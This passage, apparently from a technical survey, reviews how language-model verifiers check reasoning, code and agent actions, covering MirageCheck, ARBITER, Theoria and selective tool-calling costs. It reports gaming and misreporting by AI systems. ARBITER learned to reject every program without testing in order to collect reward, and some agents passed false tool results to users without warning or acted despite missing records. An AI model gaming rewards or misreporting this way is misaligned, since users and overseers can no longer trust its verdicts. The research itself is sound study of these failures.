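The translation into triples is a likely source of false alarms, because a triple has no obvious place for a date, a doubt or a negation. The software also counts two triples as matching when their parts are similar enough in meaning, which could make it miss some real differences. GraphRail takes the requirements from the question rather than from the reasoning, which gives it some protection against misread questions. But it runs no searches of its own, so if the agent searched only for support, GraphRail can compare the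 claims only with that support.

A verifier also has to check reasoning against the documents it is given. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had two existing PRMs, one for mathematics and one for several subjects, choose among up to 128 runs of a search agent. The PRMs chose worse as the number of runs grew, and often did worse than a simple majority vote. Kim and colleagues think the PRMs rewarded coherent reasoning without checking whether the documents supported it, so a larger pool gave them more convincing but unsupported answers to pick from. The researchers then trained a PRM to judge support as well as logic and used its scores to weight the vote. On HotpotQA, this raised the score for the chosen answers from 54.6 to 59.5.

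None of these checks protects against a source that is wrong. A claim can be "grounded" in a document and still be false. If the solver copied a false date from a web page and the verifier finds the same page, they will agree on the false date. Finding the date on five pages helps only if those pages got it independently, since pages that copy from one another share errors, as related models do. A verifier can reduce this risk by looking for the original record and by treating disagreement between sources as a reason to withhold its verdict.

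### Equation checkers and proof assistants

When a model decides what to test, it can fail to test the claim that misled it. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses software to choose instead. While the solver is still writing, the software picks out each finished equation, inserts sample values for the variables and compares the two sides. The false cosine rule from the ProcessBench example, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), would fail this test because at 60° the left side is 0.5 and the right side is −0.5.

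If the sides differ, the software deletes everything the solver wrote after the faulty step and adds a remark that starts "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values. The solver continues from there and has to find the correction itself.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, running each one five times. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 48.2% for a Gemma model with 12 billion, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a Qwen model with 4 billion. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers in which the checker had found a fault, and stayed about the same on the rest.

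The checker found a fault in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It skips definitions, as well as equations whose two sides contain different variables, because such equations are often conditions to solve rather than claims. It also checks each equation separately, so in the coin problem it would accept both 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26 and 26/32 = 13/16.

Judging a step in isolation also causes false alarms. The equation a³ + b³ + c³ = 3abc is true if a + b + c = 0, and √(x² + 2x + 1) = x + 1 is true if x is at least −1. A problem may state these conditions, but the checker doesn't read it. If the checker tries a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2 in the first equation, or x = −3 in the second, it will reject a correct step.

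Elimelech and colleagues give no false alarm rate, but their figures suggest that the checker often interrupts solutions that would have succeeded. It found a fault in at least 53% of the larger Qwen model's answers, but only 37.6% were wrong without the checker. Even if it flagged 72% of the wrong answers, the highest rate for any of the models, it must also have flagged about two in five of the right ones. Some of these flags will mark real slips that the solver later corrected or that didn't affect the answer. The rest are false alarms, and the net gain in accuracy suggests that the solver usually recovers from them.

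A checker can avoid some false alarms by looking at what happens later in the solution. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x + 6 = x², which has the solutions 3 and −2, but only 3 solves the original equation. A checker that requires every step to be reversible would reject the squaring, and one that ignores reversibility would accept −2. The checker in *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) accepts squaring as long as the solution later tests every candidate in the original equation and discards those that fail.

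Proof assistants such as Lean check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, and they can take conditions like a + b + c = 0 into account, but translating steps into a form they can check is harder. *VeryTrace* (2026) has a language model break each step into a claim, the earlier facts it depends on, any assumptions and, for calculations, an expression a computer can evaluate. In any of these parts, the model can add something the solver never wrote or copy a premise the problem never stated.

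A failed proof is also ambiguous, because the step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that gives students feedback on their proofs, the prover sometimes failed on valid steps, for example when a student used an uncommon strategy. Experts judged that 61 of LeanSide's 97 error messages about steps correctly identified what was wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a second review. After the system finds possible errors in a rewritten proof, a model compares each one with the original proof and separates real errors from those the rewriting introduced.

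A successful proof can mislead too. If the premises of a formal statement contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof assistant will accept it even if it is worthless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) therefore tests formal statements before anyone tries to prove them. It checks that the meaning matches the source, that the equation holds for actual numbers, and that the premises can all be true at once. These tests catch missing premises and wrong signs, which a proof assistant can't identify as translation errors.

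### Errors that leave no trace in the steps

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, set out which errors a step check can and can't detect. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what is known and what remains to be found. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Language models with web search then judge each change separately.

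This format is good at exposing hidden premises. Suppose a solution divides both sides by x without establishing that x isn't zero. A reader can easily miss this assumption in ordinary prose. In Theoria, the condition "x is not zero" either appears as a new entry with no justification or is missing, which leaves the division without a basis. The same rule should help with the missing premises in VAIR, because a fact deleted from the problem can't count as given.

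Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that Theoria's format would help catch hidden premises and invented citations, but not arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in prose. They tested this on 95 proofs with one planted error each. GPT-5.5 judged each proof once in Theoria's format and once as a whole, with web search both times.

| Planted error | Caught by step | Caught as a whole |
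|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The results match the prediction, but the difference for invented citations is only two proofs. A judge that had merely become stricter would probably have caught more errors of every kind, although the judges caught so many of the other errors that there was little room for improvement.

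The advantage didn't carry over to choosing right answers. On 185 expert-level questions, Theoria approved 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. Two judges that scored each solution as a whole did about as well, with 97 and 98 matches among their 105 highest-scoring answers. Theoria declined the other 80 questions, including 58 where the solver's original answer was right.

Saldivar and Slivinski then state the limit of the method as a proposition. If an error changes none of the recorded states, and every change between states has a valid justification, no verifier that uses only this record can detect the error. The proposition is nearly true by definition, but it applies equally to code, search and formal proof when their queries come only from the steps. In one of their examples, "at most" in the problem becomes "at least" in the initial state. In the coin problem, the record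 would begin with the goal of finding the probability of at least two heads. Every later step would be correct, and a proof assistant could prove that the probability is exactly 13/16.

Theoria's remedy is a separate judge that compares the initial state with the problem's text. Like the second coin program, this check uses the original wording that the steps had replaced. The judge is still a language model and can also misread the problem.

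The problem in their other example is harder to fix. A word's meaning can shift over several steps, each acceptable by itself. A solution might use "rate" for a speed at the start and for a price per hour at the end. The initial state would match the problem, so comparing the two wouldn't help. To find the shift, a verifier would have to follow the word through the whole solution, which checking one step at a time doesn't do.

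## Making the verdict depend on the evidence

A verifier can be given the fact that settles a claim and still reach the wrong verdict. Jin and colleagues asked five small models to judge claims about the position of an annotated region in a medical image, such as whether its centre lies left or right of the middle. Without help, 55% of their verdicts were right, hardly better than guessing. When the prompt included the region's true horizontal coordinate, which settles a left-or-right claim, only 60% were right. Including the true but irrelevant other coordinate didn't help (53%).

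Agents that gather evidence for themselves often ignore it too. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that ran simulated experiments. In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Contrary evidence led the agent to revise a belief in only 26% of the runs. A language model labelled the runs. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do better. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters removed a record that an agent needed before acting. The agents still acted in about half of the runs, and nearly all of those runs included a call to the affected tool.

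A verifier can also notice the evidence and explain it away, as GPT 6 Astra did with the invented laws in the toy-truck solution, or it can misread the evidence. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) had language models classify network traffic using reports from four detectors, some of which Zhang had corrupted. The models also saw a score from an independent check, which pointed to the right class every time. When the same three detectors kept reporting a false label, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted that label in 43% of cases. A fixed rule that used the same score never adopted the false label, though it often gave no verdict.

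Zhang found that the model often misread the score. A revised prompt stated in words which label the check supported, and the model had to repeat that label before giving its verdict. With this prompt, the model got every case right. However, the revision was a response to failures in the test set, so this result may overstate how well the prompt works.

Some checks couldn't have exposed the error in the first place. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash overlooked a spatial problem in the evidence it was reviewing. It called a verification tool that doesn't assess whether locations are plausible, and took the reply as confirmation because the timestamps matched. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It confirms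 the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

### What makes a check discriminating

A check is discriminating if its possible outcomes favour different verdicts. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one of them:

LR = P(outcome | claim is true) / P(outcome | claim is false)

Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after the check. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

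Suppose a solver's answer is that a mass lies in the left half of a scan, and such answers are right 40% of the time. The verifier queries a vision model about whether the scan shows a mass. The model will output "yes" whichever half the mass is in, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the solver is right stays at 40%.

Asking which half the mass is in would help show whether the solver is right. Suppose the vision model replies "left" 80% of the time when the mass is on the left and 30% of the time when it is on the right. A reply of "left" then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 (0.8/0.3) and raises the chance that the solver is right to 64%. A reply of "right" has a ratio of 0.29 (0.2/0.7) and lowers that chance to 16%.

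One outcome of a check can support a claim only if another outcome would count against the claim, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. A check that always passes therefore provides no evidence for the claim.

Language models left to choose their own checks often choose weak ones. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may propose 8, 10, 12, which can't distinguish the two rules because it fits both. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish them, since it fits only the real rule. In the adapted experiment, Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on proposed about seven triples that fitted its current guess for each one that didn't.

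Among models that reason before answering, two prompts that encouraged them to consider opposites or a complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among the other models, one of the two prompts lowered success on average. Jhaveri and colleagues also point out that a test that fits the guess can still be useful, because it can fail if the true rule is narrower than the guess.

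### How MirageCheck works

MirageCheck, the repaired verifier that Jin and colleagues used in their correction loop, tries to make the check capable of distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and then to base the verdict on the check's result. It uses the same model at every stage, with no external tool, and rechecks only the answers that the model accepted in an ordinary verification.

1. Contrast: the model answers the original question again without seeing the candidate, which produces a rival answer. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to separate them.
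2. Measure: in a fresh context, the model gets the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it sees, and later stages can't change the record.
3. Bind: the model gets the record and the two answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer is the candidate. It picks the answer that the record supports. If that is the candidate, the acceptance stands. Otherwise MirageCheck revokes it.

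In the scan example, the candidate might be "left" and the rival "right". The question would be which half of the image contains the mass, and MirageCheck would revoke the acceptance if the record was "right half". With a record of "left half", the candidate would remain accepted even though the model had just given a different answer, because the rival answer doesn't count as a vote.

### What MirageCheck gains and what it costs

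The table compares MirageCheck with ordinary verification and with the strongest rival method, in which the model describes the relevant findings before it is given the candidate. The rates are averages over the six models from VeriMap, and sensitivity d′ and criterion c are calculated from these rates.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
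| Ordinary verification | 81% | 71% | 0.34 | −0.72 |
| Findings described first | 74% | 59% | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| MirageCheck | 64% | 45% | 0.50 | −0.12 |

MirageCheck's false acceptance rate is 14.6 points lower than the rival method's. Jin and colleagues also report averages by dataset, which give a difference of 19.4 points, even though both sets of averages should cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset.

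Much of the improvement over ordinary verification comes from stricter judging. If the ordinary verifier became strict enough to accept only 45% of wrong answers, with no change in d′, it would still accept about 58% of right ones. MirageCheck accepts 64% of right answers, so the new procedure itself adds about six percentage points at that level of strictness.

The recheck revoked about 37% of the false acceptances but also about 21% of the true ones. Failing it is therefore weak evidence against an answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. On the PMC-VQA dataset, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. If 41% of the answers are right, as in the correction loop, an accepted answer is right about 50% of the time with MirageCheck and 44% without it.

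The results also depended on the model. HuatuoGPT-Vision still accepted 67% of its wrong answers. For MedGemma, MirageCheck was hardly better than describing the findings first.

Still, the targeted question seems to catch errors that re-solving the problem doesn't. On PMC-VQA, Jin and colleagues tried revoking an acceptance whenever the model gave a different answer with the candidate hidden. This lowered the false acceptance rate only from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. So most of the errors MirageCheck caught must have been ones the model repeated when asked again.

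Jin and colleagues also removed one stage at a time on a subset of another dataset. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

| Version | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 53.0% | 58.3% |
| Without Contrast | 72.4% | 53.5% |
| Without Measure | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| Without Bind | 68.8% | 45.4% |

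These results show that the stages depend on one another, but they don't explain why, because Jin and colleagues removed a stage without replacing it. A second experiment kept every stage but showed the model information that is normally hidden. Showing it both answers during Measure raised false acceptance by 3.0 points. Revealing which answer was the candidate during Bind raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Hiding this information therefore helps a little, but basing the verdict on the answer to a specific question probably matters more.

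MirageCheck needed about nine model requests per answer on two of the datasets, whereas ordinary verification needs one. The extra requests alone don't explain the gain. In a comparison on two datasets, MirageCheck accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76%. However, fewer than half of the cases had usable verdicts from all the methods compared.

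### Rewarding evidence that someone can run

Training can also teach a verifier to look for discriminating evidence. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that judges programs written for programming contests. It reads the problem and one program, can write and run its own tests, and then gives a verdict and a diagnosis. If it rejects the program for any reason other than a failure to compile, it also submits a short script that generates an input meant to make the program fail.

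One of ARBITER's successes shows how a discriminating input differs from an ordinary test. A program for a problem about cows playing rock, paper, scissors had passed every official test. ARBITER compared it with a slower, simpler solution on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers. It then found a loop whose running time grows with the square of the number of cows that share a strategy. When ARBITER gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, the program had to run 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit. The 2,000 earlier tests were no evidence against this fault, because a correct but slow program would have passed them all.

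Deng and colleagues first rewarded the model only for reaching the right verdict. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per run to below one. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the training data, 85% of the programs were faulty, so the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting every program without testing it.

They then split the reward for rejecting a faulty program as follows.

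| What the verifier achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Submits a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that the problem allows | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A verifier that rejected every program would earn an average of 0.85 under the first scheme, but less than 0.1 under this one if it also submitted no script.

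Accepting a correct program earns the full score of 1.00 without any evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct. A counterexample proves that a program is faulty, but failing to find one is only partial evidence that it is correct. On the hard part of Deng and colleagues' benchmark, ARBITER found counterexamples for 79% of the faulty programs. Its search fails on every correct program and on 20.6% of the faulty ones, so a failed search there favours correctness by a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 (1/0.206).

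The next table gives results on that part of the benchmark, which has 630 programs, two-thirds of them faulty. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that are accepted. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Verifier | Precision | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with tools | 59% | 61% | 21% | 1.1 |
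| ARBITER | 83% | 67% | 7% | 1.9 |
| Earlier version | 78% | 77% | 11% | 2.0 |
| Earlier version, with a penalty for false acceptances | 81% | 63% | 7% | 1.8 |

Training with the new reward raised both precision and recall. The last two rows come from a separate experiment, in which Deng and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each false acceptance. Precision rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but recall fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. The penalty made the verifier stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones, and Deng and colleagues left it out of the final model.

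The counterexamples also worked more often when the diagnosis was correct, even though the diagnoses themselves earned no reward. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the submitted input worked for 72% of the correct diagnoses and 10% of the wrong or empty ones.

ARBITER doesn't outperform every larger model, though. GPT-5.5 without tools gave the right verdict on 91% of the hard programs, compared with 85% for ARBITER.

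### Enforcing the dependence by procedure or by reward

MirageCheck makes the verdict depend on the evidence by withholding the image in the last stage, so the model can't look again and repeat its first impression. This requires no training or answer key, and it applies to every acceptance. However, if the model misreads the image during Measure, the verdict will be based on that misreading. External tools create a similar risk. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents sometimes questioned a false tool result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning.

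ARBITER's reward trains the model to test programs, but the model can still accept one without testing it. The method also needs an automatic way to check evidence. Deng and colleagues had reference solutions and programs that rejected illegal inputs. There is no obvious equivalent for a medical image or a historical claim, where someone would first have to establish the right answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that procedure can fix the problem. In their statistical analysis of agents' success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose set-ups, neither of which forced the agent to use its results.

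Stricter procedures have changed behaviour in other experiments. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that search agents usually recognized useless results but kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on only 1 of 292 questions. The only setup in which every model's stopping followed its own judgments was one where the surrounding software enforced it.

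Oh and colleagues tested which part of such a procedure matters. Their system, BlackSwan, checks an agent's actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, before they take effect. The model first predicts what the action will achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence. It must mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle before acting, and a single confirmed suspicion blocks the action.

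They varied two features separately on 417 difficult tasks in simulated apps. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| What the verifier looks for | List fixed before gathering evidence | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only when the model had to produce a fixed list of suspected faults first. Oh and colleagues suggest that without such a list, a model tends to raise only concerns that seem easy to resolve. The fixed list also lets the software stop the model from silently dropping a suspected fault once the evidence comes in.

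## What tool calls cost and which steps to spend them on

Best-of-N makes verification expensive, because the verifier has to judge every step of every solution. For N solutions of T steps each, the cost is roughly

cost = N · T · (r + p · (q + e + d))

Reading and judging one step costs r, and the verifier calls a tool for a share p of the steps. Each call adds the cost of writing the query (q), executing it (e) and reading the result (d).

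Calling a tool at every step of 64 ten-step solutions takes 640 calls. TIM-PRM, the verifier that sends questions about images to a separate vision model, makes far fewer. Kuang and colleagues found that its larger version calls that model on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones. At 21.6%, the 64 solutions would need about 138 calls.

Calling the tool on fewer steps cuts total compute by a smaller percentage than it cuts calls, because the verifier still reads all 640 steps. Suppose reading a step takes one unit of compute and a call takes three. Reading then takes 640 units however often the verifier calls the tool. Calls at every step bring the total to 2,560 units, while calls on 21.6% of steps bring it to about 1,055, which is 78% fewer calls but only 59% less compute.

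### Tokens, waiting time and fees

A verifier can make few tool calls and still use many tokens and take a long time. AgentV-RL, the mathematics verifier that Zhang and colleagues built, runs an average of 1.6 Python programs per solution, with a cap of three, or about 100 calls for 64 solutions. But it uses 8,349 tokens per solution and takes 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model.

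Most of the extra tokens probably come from the verifier's planning and analysis, which take about 11 rounds, rather than from the programs. The cap on calls does little to reduce token use because it blocks only about 2% of attempted calls. The forward and backward passes take 159 and 164 seconds, and running both at once on separate hardware would nearly halve the wait without saving any tokens.

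The equation checker that Elimelech and colleagues built uses much less computing. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so 640 checks would need at most 16 seconds of processor time. The solver keeps writing on the graphics processor (GPU) while the check runs. When a check fails, the software discards only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average, depending on the model. Answers became 6% to 7% longer, mainly because the solver had to redo the faulty steps.

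TIM-PRM must pause at each call because its analysis depends on the tool's reply. These pauses make batching less efficient. A GPU is most efficient when it generates the next token for many texts at once, and a text waiting for a tool drops out of the batch. The GPU then either keeps that text's intermediate results in memory, which leaves less room for other texts, or recomputes them later.

Tool calls also delay the result, because best-of-N can't choose a solution until all of them have been scored. Suppose each call takes two seconds and the verifier checks all 64 solutions in parallel. With a call at every step, each solution spends 20 seconds waiting. At TIM-PRM's rate, the average wait falls to about 4 seconds, but if the calls are distributed at random, the slowest solution will probably need five or six calls, which take 10 to 12 seconds. Making 78% fewer calls therefore shortens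 the overall wait by only about half.

Fees depend on who runs the tool. Providers of search engines and commercial models charge for use, while a local code interpreter costs almost nothing per call. A price comparison can therefore make a method look cheap if it leaves out the cost of the developer's own hardware.

### What skipping calls does to accuracy

If a verifier calls a tool on only some of the wrong steps, its false acceptance rate (FAR) is a weighted average:

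FAR = w · FAR_tool + (1 − w) · FAR_read

w is the share of wrong steps that get a call, FAR_tool is the FAR for steps with a call, and FAR_read is the FAR for steps the verifier only reads. Kuang and colleagues don't report FAR_tool or FAR_read, so the values used here, 0.1 and 0.5, are assumptions. With TIM-PRM's w of 0.204, the FAR would be 0.42, compared with 0.1 if every step got a call. Lowering it to 0.2 would take calls on 75% of the wrong steps.

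The same average applies to correct steps, where skipping calls can help. If calling the tool on every correct step would lower the true acceptance rate from 0.95 to 0.90 because of the tool's mistakes, calling it on 21.6% of them lowers the rate only to 0.94.

This calculation assumes that the steps that get a call are typical of the rest. A good trigger (the rule that decides when to call a tool) would do better by picking out wrong steps that the verifier would otherwise accept. Suppose 64 of the 640 steps are wrong and the verifier would accept half of them from reading alone. A perfect trigger would need only 32 calls to reduce the FAR to 0.05. No such trigger exists, because it would require knowing in advance which acceptances are mistakes, but the example shows how much the number of calls needed depends on which steps get them.

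### Choosing the steps

TIM-PRM plans how to check each step, and that plan determines whether it calls the tool. It calls the tool at nearly the same rate for correct and incorrect steps, so its plans are no better than chance at identifying the incorrect ones. Kuang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model decides based on the kind of task, such as reading a chart. That seems plausible, but it means most calls go to steps that were already correct.

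Training can improve how the model decides when to call a tool. *LocalAgent* (2026) first tests whether the model answers each training example correctly with and without tools. Training then rewards valid calls on examples the model got right only with tools, and slightly penalizes calls on examples it got right without them. Failed and repeated calls score lowest. Because the test uses actual results, it can identify cases where the model was confident but wrong without tools and right with them.

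A more common trigger is uncertainty, which Kuang and colleagues suggest using to reduce TIM-PRM's overhead. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answers directly when its confidence exceeds a threshold and uses its tools otherwise. This avoids many needless calls and keeps misleading search results away from questions the agent would have answered correctly without them.

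However, the most harmful errors of a verifier with confirmation bias may be the ones it makes with high confidence. Suppose it reads 100 wrong steps and accepts 50, 40 of them with high confidence and 10 with low confidence. It also rejects 10 steps with low confidence. An uncertainty trigger sends the 20 low-confidence steps to the tool, which wrongly accepts two. The 40 high-confidence false acceptances remain, so the FAR is 42%, the same as 20 randomly chosen calls would achieve on average.

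Reading the solver's text can create this confidence. If a solution states that sales were 117 and the verifier misreads the heatmap to match, it won't be uncertain enough to call a tool. Shared errors have the same effect, since a verifier that shares the solver's false belief about cosines may be quite sure of it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often language models share another model's confident errors in a related task, grading texts against written criteria. It compared three language models with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities without explanation. In the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts made the same error, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent.

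Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the results of a cascade, which keeps Jev's confident verdicts and passes the other cases to a language model. Even with the best possible cutoffs, cascades that used the three language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Passing on the confident cases too would have helped little, because the second judge mostly makes the same mistakes. A tool that supplies new evidence could correct mistakes in those cases, so skipping them would miss more corrections with a tool than with a second judge.

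The overlap in errors isn't always this large. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 shared only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on the JudgeBench benchmark. The first judge's confidence also has to vary enough to help decide which cases to pass on. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this kind of cascade for educational assessment. One small Gemini model reported nearly the same confidence everywhere, so its confidence couldn't be used to choose which cases to pass on. With a small Claude model, whose confidence was more informative, a cascade matched a large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost.

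If the type of claim determines when to call a tool, the solver's misplaced confidence can't prevent a check. Elimelech and colleagues' software checks every suitable equation, however confident the solver's wording is. A similar rule for images could require asking a tool about every step that takes a value from a figure. Such rules lead to many routine calls, so they best suit tools that use little compute. They also miss errors in other kinds of steps, such as a prose step that misstates the problem.

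Another option is to recheck only the steps that the verifier accepts, as MirageCheck does with whole answers. This covers every false acceptance, even those the verifier is confident in. But it saves few calls, because most steps in a typical solution are correct. If 90% of steps are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of those and half of the wrong ones, it accepts 90.5% of all steps. In the example with 640 steps, that would still mean 579 calls.

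With best-of-N, a developer could use fewer tool calls by having a verifier without tools score all 64 solutions, then checking every step of only the five highest-scoring ones, which takes 50 calls. A persuasive but wrong solution would also do the most damage if it were among these five. The drawback is that the tool would never check a correct solution that the first verifier ranked below the top five.

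The choice of which steps to check can also depend on how much harm an error would do. *CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, multiplies the estimated probability that an action is wrong by the harm it would do, and weighs the result against the cost of checking. In written reasoning, checking for a misread number in the first step may be more useful than checking a doubtful remark at the end, because later steps build on that number. However, even an important step gets low priority if its estimated probability of error is close to zero.

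Some verifiers also choose between quick and slow ways of gathering evidence. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which judges agents that operate desktop software, starts with the screenshots already recorded and operates the software itself only if they are ambiguous or incomplete. This saves time, but if a screenshot wrongly looks conclusive, the verifier will again skip the more thorough check.

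### Results of selective verification

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective verification on coding agents, which fix software problems through a series of edits and commands. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the agent generates alternatives, and the small model picks the best one. The extra computation goes to generating and comparing actions rather than calling an outside tool, but the problem of choosing which steps to spend it on is the same.

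To train the small model, Zou and colleagues ran alternative actions from successful coding sessions and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 then scored each action based on its result. The next table shows results for the agent MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 real software problems, with cost relative to running the agent alone.

| Method | Steps with alternatives | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
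| Every step, judged by the agent's own model | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, judged by a small model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Selective, small model before training | 12.6% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| Selective, small model after training | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The savings over checking every step are large, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. It was 1.7 points, or about nine problems, and results varied by around a point between runs. Zou and colleagues also chose this agent's threshold using 202 of the same problems. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is a cleaner test because they didn't tune the threshold for it. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

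Both cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model. That model has to score every proposed action, about 46 per problem for MiniMax-M2.7, and the best version writes a list of criteria before each score. In terms of the cost formula, Zou and colleagues reduced p to 3.4% and set r, the cost of reading, to zero, so a developer who pays for that reading would save less than the figures suggest.

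Their preliminary tests suggest that which steps are chosen matters more than how many. Generating alternatives only in the closing phase of a task, about 4% of steps, solved 76.6% of problems at 1.29 times the cost. Generating them at every fifth step solved 75.0%, slightly fewer than with no verification, at 1.39 times the cost. These were single runs, and the 1.29 figure leaves out the work of identifying the closing phase.

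More checking can lower accuracy. On the 202 problems, one trained version did best when it intervened on 0.47% of steps, solving 72.3%. When it intervened on every step, it solved 67.2%, while the agent alone solved 68.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned to compare very different actions, but the alternatives the agent generated were similar to each other.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) reports a similar finding in mathematics. In this system, a small Llama model proposes several possible next steps and a PRM decides which are acceptable. To save PRM calls, software first discards steps that break explicit rules, such as using an undefined symbol. A learned score then ranks the rest, and the spread of these scores determines how many of them the PRM checks.

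| Version | PRM calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Discard rule-breaking steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank the steps | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number checked | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions at each stage, reached 51.8% with 64 calls. By these figures, Qu's method uses 30% fewer calls, although the paper's summary reports 44%. Accuracy may have risen partly because fewer checks give a verifier that accepts too much fewer chances to accept a wrong step. The call counts also leave out the ranking model.

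Verifiers without tools can save computation in a similar way. *Dyve* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier to approve an obviously correct step with a single token and to write a long analysis for a harder one. The verifier stops at the first error. Training it to recognize which steps need the analysis raised its F1 score on ProcessBench by 2.3 points, to 58.3, on one set of competition problems and by 9.5 points, to 47.2, on the hardest set. The verifier was also faster than an untrained reasoning model that analyzed every step.

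Solvers also spend tokens rechecking their own work. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that 85% to 95% of reasoning models' rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Their system compares each new recheck with past ones and prompts the model to move on if similar ones found no errors. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy.

But a record of past rechecks can hide shared errors. If a model repeatedly confirms a false rule, every check of that rule will be recorded as finding no problem, unless the labelling catches the mistake. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label the outcomes, which helps only with errors that GPT-5 recognizes. A record of checks that found no problem is better evidence for skipping a call if an outside tool performed them.

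### Spending the budget on more solutions or longer reasoning

The money spent on verification could instead pay for more solutions and a majority vote over their answers. In the earlier example, suppose writing a step costs one unit, the same as reading it. Writing 64 solutions and calling a tool at every step then costs 3,200 units, enough to write 320 solutions without verification. Calling a tool on 21.6% of steps lowers the total, but it would still pay for about 170 unverified solutions.

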